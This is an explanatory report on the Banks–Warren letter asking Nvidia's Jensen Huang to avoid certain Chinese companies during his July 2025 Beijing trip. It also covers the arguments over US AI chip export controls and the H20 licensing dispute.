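# The Banks–Warren letter to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about his July 2025 trip to China

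## What the senators asked and why

On July 11, 2025, two members of the US Senate Banking Committee wrote to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, about his upcoming trip to Beijing. They were Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's top Democrat. The senators asked Huang not to meet Chinese companies that worked with China's military or intelligence services, were on the Entity List, a US trade-restriction list, or were suspected of undermining US export controls. Huang made the trip, and during it Nvidia announced that it would resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip whose export Washington had halted that spring (Catterall, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘doing our best’ to serve China*).

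The matter concerned the committee because it oversees export control policy. Senators invoked that role again in a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Huang went to China for the China International Supply Chain Expo, which ran from July 16 to 20. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade invited him, according to iChongqing's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Attend Opening Ceremony of 3rd CISCE* (2025). It was his third visit to China that year.

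Reports differ on when Huang travelled. Reuters reported in Business Day that he planned to visit China on Friday, July 11, the day of the letter. Capital Brief, citing Bloomberg, also put the trip on Friday, a day after his meeting with President Trump, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Meets With Trump Ahead of CEO’s China Trip* (2025) says only that the meeting came "days before" the trip. NetEase's *黄仁勋回应大热天穿皮夹克* gives his arrival as Tuesday, July 15, which looks too late, because photographs of Huang with the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, reportedly taken in Beijing, surfaced on Monday, July 14, as Chen noted in *Jensen Huang meets Lei Jun as Nvidia prepares Beijing expo debut*. The trade council CCPIT's notice, *Ren Hongbin Meets NVIDIA Founder and CEO Jensen Huang Visiting China* (2025), places him in the city on July 15. He was very probably in Beijing by July 14, and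 he may have left the United States on Friday or over the weekend. The senators published their request before the first of his meetings there came to light.

### Chips, licences and the Entity List

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. The design also suits AI, because training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Most advanced AI now trains and runs on GPUs. Nvidia is the leading maker because of its software as well as its hardware. Programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, and moving their work to another company's chips takes effort. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO to hold media briefing in Beijing on July 16* (2025) gave CUDA as the reason Chinese companies still craved Nvidia's chips despite growing competition from Huawei and other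 Chinese makers.

Export controls are US rules that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It gives permission through export licences, which it can grant, refuse or attach conditions to. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

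The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations that may not receive US-controlled items without a licence. For most of them, the requirement covers not just advanced chips but everything under BIS rules, including goods that a seller could otherwise ship without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments decides on additions. It can add an organisation that has no criminal conviction, but it needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to think the organisation is acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy.

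The senators worry about civilian buyers because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology and companies to military use. In a later letter, quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider* (2026), they wrote that processors bought for commercial AI work "can be redirected to serve the People's Liberation Army". If they are right, a buyer's civilian business is weak evidence about where its chips will end up. But the policy alone does not show that any particular company has supplied the army, and their request to Huang depends on which companies are "working with" it.

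The chip limits were less than three years old when the senators wrote. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sales to China of chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's best AI chips at the time, the A100 and H100, exceeded both. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower data links and so needed no licence. A year later BIS replaced the data-link test with limits based on total processing performance, a measure of computing speed adjusted for number precision, and on performance relative to chip area. That blocked sales of the A800 and H800 to China, and Nvidia then made the H20, with computing power reduced to meet the new limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "diffusion" rule, which would have extended licensing to much of the world.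 In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, although in May it scrapped the diffusion rule, with Huang's public approval. Nvidia warned that the H20 restriction would lead to a $5.5 billion writedown, according to Fortune, and Huang put the lost revenue at $15 billion.

BIS had twice set a limit, and both times Nvidia had lawfully designed a product that fell just below it. This is the most likely background to the senators' phrase "exploitable gaps".

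### From strategic chips to a request about meetings

Banks and Warren began their argument in the July letter by describing a "new bipartisan consensus" that the hardware behind advanced AI, including Nvidia's GPUs, is "of immense strategic importance", in a passage quoted in The Hill's *Bipartisan senators press Nvidia CEO over China trip*. They said that if American companies exported this hardware freely, it could speed up the modernisation of China's military. This part of their argument supports controlling chips but has no bearing on whom an executive may meet.

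The senators also warned that the trip "could legitimize companies that cooperate closely with the Chinese military" or could "involve discussing exploitable gaps" in US export controls. Export Compliance Daily quoted both phrases and the senators' request in *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip*.

The first harm does not depend on any export. Nvidia had just become the first company to close a trading day worth more than $4 trillion, so a public handshake with its chief executive presumably helps a Chinese firm that Washington wants others to treat with caution. Investors and foreign partners may conclude that the firm is an ordinary business partner. The resulting damage is hard to measure.

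The second harm is more concrete. A Chinese customer knows what computing power it needs, and Nvidia knows where the legal thresholds lie, so together they can work out which product would serve the customer best without requiring a licence. Nvidia had such a product in view at the time. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO hopes to meet Chinese top policymakers next week FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report that a chip tailored to China, a modified version of an existing Nvidia processor, could appear as early as September. A less innocent conversation could turn to how controlled chips might reach China through other countries. The argument is weaker because Nvidia already had employees in China who could hold either conversation without Huang, though as chief executive he could also commit the company to a product.

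The senators concluded from these premises that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for an American chief executive to meet companies that break US law and are "actively developing military capabilities". Their request is broader than this justification, which describes only companies that do both. It covers any company that works with the military or intelligence services, any company on the Entity List whatever the reason for its listing, and any company "suspected to have engaged in activities that undermine export controls". A company could fit the last description without doing any military work or being shown to have broken a law.

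The request covered companies but not government officials, although talks with officials were a large part of Huang's plan. He hoped to see Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard, and Capital Brief reported that he also hoped to see the commerce minister. He could have met all three and still complied fully with the letter.

### What force the request had

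Huang was free to ignore the letter. Two senators cannot forbid a private citizen to hold a meeting, and their letter was not a subpoena, which requires a committee's authority. Warren, as leader of the minority, could not have issued one alone. She still could not compel him in June 2026, when he declined her invitation to testify at a public hearing about AI. The Senate Banking Committee published the invitation as *Warren Calls on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang to Testify* (2026) and her complaint about his refusal as *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*.

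The Entity List also did not make the request legally binding. It restricts what a listed company may receive, so an American executive does not need a licence to shake hands with the company's head, listen to a sales pitch or talk about the state of the industry.

The export rules can also apply to what Huang tells these companies. Under the BIS rules, technology is an item that a person can export, including by speaking to a foreigner. If an Nvidia engineer explained to a listed company how to lay out an unpublished chip design, that would count as an export, just as shipping chips would, and it would almost certainly require a licence because the company is listed. Information that Nvidia has already published, such as a product manual on its website, generally falls outside the rules. An executive can therefore lawfully meet a listed company, but one careless sentence could break the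 law. Much talk of "gaps" would probably be lawful, because the thresholds are public and pointing out that a product falls below them discloses no controlled technology, although helping a buyer to evade the rules is itself a violation. The senators were therefore asking for restraint in conversations that the law mostly does not restrict.

Some parts of the request would also have been harder to comply with than others. The Entity List is public, and a company's lawyers can search it by name in minutes, though in July 2025 they would still have had to consider subsidiaries, because a parent company's listing did not automatically cover separate legal entities it owned. Military ties are harder to check. The Pentagon publishes a list of Chinese companies it considers military, but the senators' phrase "working with" could cover many firms that are not on it.

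The request is harder to apply to suspected companies, because no register lists them and the senators did not specify who must suspect a company or on how much evidence. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the AI company DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations and had sought to use shell companies to get around the chip controls, as Business Day recounted. Anyone who had read that story could call DeepSeek a suspected company. But unlike a listing, a remark to a news agency comes with no published finding, and the company has no set procedure for contesting it. Other suspicions are recorded in files that Nvidia cannot see, and buyers use shell companies so that the seller will not recognise them. If the request covered every suspected company, Huang could not have known whether he was complying. The senators probably meant only the firms already in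 the news, which he could have managed to avoid.

The letter carried political weight because Congress can change the law, and members had already proposed a bill that would require AI chip companies to verify where their products are. Warren had also written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had power over licences, on April 14, 2025, pressing him to restrict the H20 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China*, 2025).

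### The earlier letter about Shanghai

Banks and Warren had written to Huang once before. On May 16 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia planned a research centre in Shanghai, and on May 28 the two senators sent him a letter raising three concerns about it. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published the letter in full.

One of the senators' concerns was that Nvidia's knowledge could leak. Nvidia had said that its core GPU designs would remain outside China. The senators replied that Nvidia is fundamentally a design and software company whose most valuable property is knowledge, which can leave a building "without physical evidence and without a license". For the same reason, a conversation can count as an export under the rules.

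They also objected to the centre's reported purpose of studying what Chinese customers wanted and the technical requirements for satisfying export controls. They wrote that this work risked violating "the spirit, if not the written word" of the regulations, but they did not allege a breach. They added that the project would erode trust between Nvidia and Congress.

The senators' last concern was that engineers Nvidia trained in Shanghai might go on to build its Chinese competitors. They cited Biren Technology, a GPU maker under US sanctions, which they said former Nvidia employees in China had founded. This argument has the clearest precedent of the three. It is also the hardest to limit to a new building, because it applies equally to the staff Nvidia already had in Shanghai.

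The senators asked Nvidia to respond by June 20. They asked what research would take place at the site, which types of chip Nvidia would design there, and how the performance targets compared with the control thresholds. They also wanted to know how much the company would spend, how many engineers would work there, and what share of the technical staff would be Chinese nationals. Another question was whether Nvidia sought to raise the AI capabilities of its chips substantially "while technically staying below export control thresholds," the central issue in the later dispute. Other questions covered the choice of China over the United States or an allied country, safeguards against theft and poaching, any subsidies from Chinese authorities, and what Nvidia would do if those authorities demanded its technology as a condition of market access.

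The Office of Senator Jim Banks released the letter in *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (2025), with a statement from each senator. Banks said no American company should help the Chinese Communist Party "close the AI gap". Warren asked whether Nvidia was putting its "bottom line" ahead of American security and prosperity.

A Nvidia spokesperson said the company was only leasing new space for existing employees, Export Compliance Daily reported. If so, the centre was a smaller change than the senators feared, and there was less reason to worry about new hires. But most of their questions were about what employees would work on there, which the lease does not settle. The senators were evidently not reassured, because in July they cited the Shanghai site again as an example of how Nvidia's actions could support China's AI and chip industries.

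### Nvidia's reply to the July letter

An Nvidia spokesperson answered the July letter in an emailed statement that began, "America wins when U.S. technology sets the global standard." The spokesperson said that China has one of the world's largest populations of developers, who create open-source foundation models (general-purpose AI models that anyone can download and adapt) and "non-military applications". The spokesperson argued that every model should run best on American technology, so that other countries have a reason to choose it too.

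The reasoning is both commercial and strategic. If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and on CUDA, their models will work best on that hardware, and users in other countries who adopt the models will want to buy it too. If the developers lose access, they will fit their models to Huawei's chips, which will then spread in the same way. Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. China brought it $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, 13% of its total sales, according to Free Malaysia Today.

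Banks and Warren had asked Huang to avoid certain companies. In the statement, the spokesperson neither agreed nor refused, and instead defended selling to China in general. The phrase "non-military applications" comes closest to addressing the senators' concern, but it assumes that civilian and military users can be kept separate. As the senators understand military-civil fusion, the Chinese state can override that separation whenever it likes.

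## Huang's visit to Beijing and his case against the controls

On July 10, 2025, the day before the senators wrote to him, Huang met President Trump at the White House. Nvidia declined to comment on the meeting, and people who knew of it would not tell Bloomberg the agenda. Fortune (2025), summarising the New York Times, described months of lobbying for permission to sell the H20 in China, in which Huang worked closely with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Huang played down his role. "I don't think I changed his mind," he told journalists in Beijing six days after the meeting. He said his role was to inform governments about the unintended consequences of their policies, according to AP News' *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* (2025). His account is hard to accept entirely, because Nvidia announced the return of the H20 within a week of the White House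 meeting.

### Whom he met

Huang met at least three officials in Beijing: Vice Premier He Lifeng, Commerce Minister Wang Wentao and Ren Hongbin, head of the trade council that had invited him. The letter had not asked him to avoid officials. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, Huang told Wang that the Chinese market was very attractive and that Nvidia was willing to deepen cooperation with Chinese partners in AI. Nvidia declined to add anything, Reuters reported in Malay Mail (2025).

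He also met at least two executives in private, including Lei Jun of Xiaomi. TMTPost's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Meets MiniMax Founder Yan Junjie During China Visit* dates the meeting with Lei to Sunday, July 13, a day before the photographs surfaced, which would put Huang in Beijing two days after the letter. According to GMT8 Press' *Huang Renxun* (2025), Huang said they had talked about trends in AI, including language models, self-driving cars and robots.

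The other was Yan Junjie, founder of the AI start-up MiniMax, who spent nearly two hours with Huang at his hotel. Tencent's technology news site reported the conversation on July 18, but the report disappeared the next day, according to Geopolitechs' *The third day of Jensen Huang’s visit to Beijing*. Photographs of the two men also circulated, so there is little doubt that they met, but what they discussed is not public. Huang also held a public conversation on July 17 with Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab.

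Two American lists are relevant to whether these meetings complied with the letter. The senators mentioned only the Entity List, which restricts exports. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies mainly limits the Defense Department's own purchases and does not by itself block chip exports, but a company's inclusion on it would be good evidence that the company was "working with" China's military.

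Xiaomi was probably on neither list in July 2025. The Pentagon had named it a military company in January 2021, partly because of an award that Lei had received from the Chinese state, but Xiaomi sued, a federal judge blocked the designation, and the Pentagon withdrew it that May. MiniMax was probably not on either list. Yan had been a vice president at SenseTime, a facial-recognition company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2019, but a listing does not extend to companies that employ former staff of the listed company. Wang Jian's case is less clear. The request may not have covered Zhejiang Lab, which is not a company, and Alibaba was probably on neither list at the time.

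Even a complete search of both lists would not rule out unlisted military work or an official's suspicion. No one outside Nvidia has a full list of the meetings, either. Nvidia's account mentions "government and industry officials" and an update to customers about the H20, but it names none of them. Huang may well have held other private meetings like the one with Yan.

The senators had feared that the trip would lend respectability to companies close to the military, and Huang's public remarks did so to some extent. At the expo he named nine Chinese technology companies from the stage, including DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax, and he told the press that models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba were "world class". Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since January, and a US official had accused DeepSeek of aiding China's military only weeks earlier. The senators' request covered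 only meetings, so Huang's praise did not go against it, but the praise probably improved these companies' standing more than private meetings would have.

The senators feared that Huang would discuss gaps in the export controls. He told reporters that Nvidia valued working with forward-looking companies because "their needs drive our technical evolution". On the same trip he presented the RTX Pro, a new GPU for Chinese smart factories and robot training, which Nvidia called fully compliant. This is ordinary business for a chip designer, but it is also close to the kind of exchange that worried the senators.

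### Market share and Huawei

Huang says he supports export controls in principle. In early December 2025 he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (Fortune, 2025). He objects to how far the controls on China go, and said so most bluntly on May 21, 2025, at Computex, a trade show in Taipei.

Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. SpaceDaily's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) quotes him as saying that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, and that "all in all, the export control was a failure". He considered Huawei the leader among these companies, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang condemns US chip curbs on China*.

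The share has almost certainly fallen much further since. In June 2025 Nvidia took China out of its financial forecasts (Rogelberg, 2025, *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*). Huang later said the company was "banned on both sides" and that "we have conceded essentially the entire market to them" (Broadband Breakfast, *Huang Says U.S. Risks Trailing China in AI Without Energy Reforms*). In May 2026 he said Huawei had had a record year and Chinese firms were "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*).

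"Banned on both sides" is an important qualification, because by October 2025 Chinese regulators had reportedly told domestic companies not to buy the chips Nvidia designed to meet US limits (Fortune, 2025). American rules therefore explain the fall to 50% better than they explain what came after. A falling share is also weak evidence that the controls failed, because a rule against selling Nvidia's best chips in China lowers its share there by design. The decline counts against the controls only if Chinese makers filled the gap with chips of similar quality and in similar numbers.

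David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued that they had not. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, in 2026. Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much. Feith also cited a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that estimated Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. These are estimates, and Feith was arguing for tighter controls, but Huawei's output would still be far behind even if the forecasts were off by a large margin.

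Huawei can still have a record year, because a company with a protected home market and too few chips to meet demand can sell everything it makes. The output figures suggest that Huawei is limited by manufacturing capacity, so extra customers cannot make it produce many more chips in the short run. If it lacked customers instead, Nvidia's absence would give it revenue and practice. Huawei's capacity depends largely on separate controls on chipmaking machines. Feith himself called those controls loose and said that China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Huang's argument becomes stronger the longer those purchases continue.

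Feith also denied that the controls are the cause of China's push for self-sufficiency. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls, and Beijing's wish for independence is older than the chip rules. This shows that Beijing already had enough motive, though the controls may have added to it.

### Whether scarce chips slowed Chinese developers

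Huang said in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, and by May 2026 he was saying that the Chinese had "all the chips they need". But according to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips is their biggest constraint. Their companies buy and use the chips, so their statements should carry some weight, although a company that trails its rivals also has a reason to blame its equipment.

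Smuggling is further evidence of a shortage. Feith cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally through 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be a third of all the computing power in China. The range is wide, but buyers probably would not smuggle chips they did not need. If the median is roughly right, China's recent progress depended a good deal on Nvidia hardware that the controls should have kept out, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese developers would manage on Huawei's chips alone.

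The chip shortage has also given Chinese developers a reason to use computing power more efficiently. MiniMax's M1 model uses only a quarter of the computing power of DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes), according to Geopolitechs. Such gains support Huang's case because they let Chinese developers do more with the chips they have. The shortage most likely slowed these developers without stopping them, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody knows what they would have built with more chips.

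### Building on American technology

Huang's second argument, which Nvidia's spokesperson also used against the July letter, is that the United States gains when developers everywhere, including Chinese developers, build on American chips and software. He told reporters in Washington that month that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", whereas the spokesperson had said "every model". By specifying civil models, Huang partly concedes the senators' point, but a chip runs civil and military models equally well, and Nvidia has little means of telling which its customers are training.

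Feith agreed that American technology should dominate world markets but objected to selling chips in China. The "stack" includes cloud services, AI models and applications as well as chips. More American chips in China could help Chinese firms build better models and cloud platforms, which would then compete with American ones in other countries. Nvidia would gain from the chip sales, but American companies that sell the other layers would lose business. Huang's argument is strongest if chips are the most important layer, because the chip supplier earns money from every model, whichever country it comes from.

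His argument also assumes that Chinese developers stop using Nvidia's software when they cannot lawfully import its chips, which is only partly true. Many rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which Feith described as a gap in the rules, and others use smuggled chips. Both groups presumably still write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Beijing can also push companies off American technology whenever it likes, as it reportedly tried to do in 2025, so selling chips to China may do less to keep developers on Nvidia's software than Huang supposes.

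### Whether China's military would rely on American chips

In an interview broadcast on July 13, 2025, on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025), Huang said that "we don't have to worry about" China's military using American technology because "they simply can't rely on it", as quoted in Butts's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*. He said that Washington could limit the supply at any time and that China already had "plenty of computing capacity". Benzinga's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* also quoted him as saying that the Chinese did not need Nvidia's chips "in order to build their military".

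The point about reliability has some force for equipment that an army must keep supplying for decades, but less for a data centre. Chips that have already arrived keep working after Washington stops further shipments, and models trained on them remain usable. Chinese companies face the same risk of being cut off, yet Huang said that week that their demand for the H20 was high. Armed forces may be more cautious than companies, but many Chinese buyers plainly accept the risk.

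The military also does not need to own any chips, because it can use a model that a civilian company trained on them. The senators' concern about military-civil fusion implies this route. The executives who complain of shortages contradict Huang's claim that China has "plenty" of capacity.

Some purchases also count against Huang's case. According to Feith, Reuters reported in March 2026 that two Chinese universities with close ties to the People's Liberation Army had bought from Super Micro, a server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers. Both universities were already on the Entity List. The purchases suggest that institutions close to the military want American computing hardware despite the risk, but they don't show how the universities used it. Senators who opposed sales of the H200 made a broader claim in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, quoting a Justice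 Department description of advanced chips as "integral to modern military applications". That description concerns what the chips can be used for and doesn't establish how far China's forces depend on them.

In June 2026 Huang said that before setting export controls "you have to be very specific about the risk" (Fortune, 2026). The two universities are at least a specific case. At the December 2026 hearing, Warren questioned whether Nvidia had represented the military risk accurately in its licence applications. Huang replied that the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). This claim is easier to defend than "simply can't rely", but it still allows for considerable military use of American technology.

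### Chinese sales and American research

Huang has also argued that sales in China help to pay for research in the United States. The sums are large. Evertiq's *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump ahead of China visit* (2025) quoted a remark about "the $50 billion China market". But Nvidia had stopped counting on that market by June 2025, and in October Huang said that any Chinese business would be "a bonus", so the company's research plans are unlikely to have depended on the money by then.

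The benefit also depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. If other customers would buy every chip it can make, a sale in China replaces another sale and adds little to the research budget. If Nvidia has spare chips, the sale does add to the budget, but that gain still has to be weighed against the help to Chinese competitors that Feith described.

### The case for older chips

By December 2025 Huang no longer wanted to sell China weakened chips like the H20. "We can't degrade the chips that we sell to China," he told reporters, saying Chinese buyers would not accept weakened ones. If he is right and Washington withholds the newest chips, Nvidia can sell China only older chips at full strength.

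Huang took this position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that America is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, then asked him whether Nvidia should be free to sell to China. "Only if the U.S. government determines that it is policy," he answered, according to Raw Story's *Huang snaps at GOP senator as she grills him* (2026). When she pressed him, he said that "previous-generation technologies should be able to compete around the world". Britt took that as a yes, but Huang said it was more nuanced.

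Britt based her objection on Huang's own claims. If China threatens American security and Nvidia's product can decide a nation's prosperity or security, she found it "totally unacceptable" that he still wanted the product to reach an adversary, "qualified or not". Taken literally, this would rule out every Nvidia chip, however old, although a chip matters less to security once better ones are common. But "previous-generation" is also a poor limit, because it compares a chip with Nvidia's newest product rather than with what China can make itself, which is the comparison that matters to Britt. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, yet Feith called it far beyond anything China can produce at scale. The limit also rises whenever Nvidia releases a new line, so the Blackwell chips that Trump has refused to let China buy would qualify once their successors came out.

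## The dispute over sales of the H20 chip

Nvidia had samples of the H20 within weeks of the October 2023 limits. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both tests BIS now applied, total processing performance and performance density.

### How the H20 fits under the 2023 limits

Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each input number). The full definition is in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS adds up the scores of all the processing units on a chip and uses the highest total the chip reaches at any bit length. In its example,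 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second each give a score of 4,800.

The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations or 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. Both figures give a score of 2,368. Nvidia's specifications list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, but the chip reaches that speed only by skipping some of the zeros in the tables it multiplies. BIS doesn't count this shortcut, so the figure used for the score is half as large, 989.5 trillion, and the score is 15,832. The H100 has the same processor and the same score.

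A data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. A lighter requirement, an expedited application at least 25 days before shipment, applies to chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

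According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS officials probably worried that Chinese companies would train large models on many weaker chips, each below the 4,800 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1,600 would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips, so BIS introduced a density measure, which separates newer, more efficient designs from old ones.

The H20's density is about 2.9 and the H100's is 19.4, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Both figures imply an area of about 816 square millimetres, so Nvidia evidently kept the H100's large piece of silicon and cut its speed, which lowered the density. The H20 falls just short of 2,400 on the score and just short of 3.2 on density. If Nvidia had made it 1.4% faster, it would have had to apply to BIS before each sale. The better-known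 threshold of 4,800 is about twice the H20's score, so it did not constrain the chip.

### Memory speed, which BIS did not limit

Neither test covers memory bandwidth, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* defines as the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its computing units. The H20 has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200.

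Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read that much data and only about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so a faster processor would make almost no difference to a single user. When the chip serves dozens of users at once, one reading of the parameters serves them all, but the arithmetic grows with each user, so the H100 is faster than the H20. Training is also mostly limited by arithmetic, because the chip processes large batches of text together.

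ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* put the H20's peak output 20% above the H100's on some inference work, with a 25% shorter wait between tokens when the chip serves few users. Experts disagreed over whether to judge the H20 by its BIS score, which gave it 15% of the H100's power, or by inference, where it could beat a chip Washington had banned. Those who focused on inference had the better argument by 2025, though a 20% lead on some tasks overstates the H20's general value. *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 analysis from the Institute for Progress, pointed out that developers now used inference to build models as well as to run them. They used it to generate training data, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 improved their answers by doing more of it. The institute proposed that BIS add memory bandwidth to its tests.

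The choice of measure also changes how the H20 compares with Chinese chips. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. By those figures, the 910C would score roughly 12,000 on the BIS measure, five times the H20's score, but would have about a fifth less memory bandwidth than the H20. The H20 also had more reliable software, and Nvidia could supply it in far larger numbers.

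### The licence requirement of April 2025

By early 2025 China had about 1 million H20s, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered some 1.3 million more for $16 billion, according to IFP. The institute argued that BIS could stop the order without a new regulation, because an existing rule barred exports of such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. The buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres to keep each cluster too small to count as a supercomputer, which was unlikely because AI companies gain a great deal from putting their chips together.

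On April 9 NPR reported that the administration had backed off its plan to restrict the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. The following week Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it, also on April 9, that the H20 needed a licence. The officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, thought DeepSeek's success with weaker hardware had probably added to the pressure for a ban.

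The requirement led Nvidia to write down H20 chips and parts that it had made or ordered and could no longer sell. It first put the writedown at $5.5 billion, but the final figure was $4.5 billion because it found other uses for some of the materials. Huang's $15 billion was lost revenue from sales that would have paid for those same chips, so the two figures should not be added together. His estimate is plausible, since Nvidia reported $2.5 billion in H20 sales that it could not ship in the quarter to April and expected to lose about $8 billion more in the next one.

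### The reversal and the 15% payment

In mid-July, during Huang's trip, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured the company that it would grant licences for the H20. The licence requirement remained, so BIS could still decide who got the chips and how many.

Commerce officials defended the sales by saying that Nvidia had engineered the H20 to comply with the export rules and that the sales were a reasonable compromise in trade talks over rare earth minerals, according to Gadget Review's *Behind Nvidia’s H20 Chip Drama*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on television that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The H20 had also complied with the performance limits in April, so compliance can't explain why the government changed its mind. The trade talks are a better explanation, because China had restricted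 exports of rare earth magnets that spring and Lutnick himself tied the chips to the magnets.

On August 11 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%, and he called the H20 obsolete. Six senior Senate Democrats objected in a letter four days later, according to *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). They pointed out that export law forbids fees "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. They also thought the payment might violate the Constitution, which bars taxes on exports. Although the companies had agreed to pay, a payment that a company must promise in order to get a licence is hard to distinguish from a licence fee. At the end of August Nvidia told investors that the government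 had not yet issued a regulation to put the payment into effect.

The senators called the payment "in effect, a commission on a sale". If licences bring in revenue, officials have a reason to approve exports they would otherwise refuse. This objection would hold even if a court found the arrangement lawful.

### The case against H20 sales

Two groups had written to Lutnick on July 28 to oppose the sales. *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) describes the letter from one group, five senior Senate Democrats including Warren. The senators acknowledged that the H20 was inferior to the H100 but wrote that it gave China capabilities that Chinese chips could not. They argued that Chinese companies would use it to train large models and offer them through cloud services around the world. They complained that the administration had not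 consulted Congress and was using security controls as concessions in a trade negotiation.

The other group consisted of 20 security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They rejected the description of the H20 as outdated, citing its strength at inference. They also warned that the sales would help China's military and worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States.

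Republicans also objected. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote that the H20 should be compared with chips available "at a relevant scale in the Chinese market". Lutnick had compared it with Nvidia's better products. Moolenaar's comparison is more useful for judging what China gains from a sale, because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy those products.

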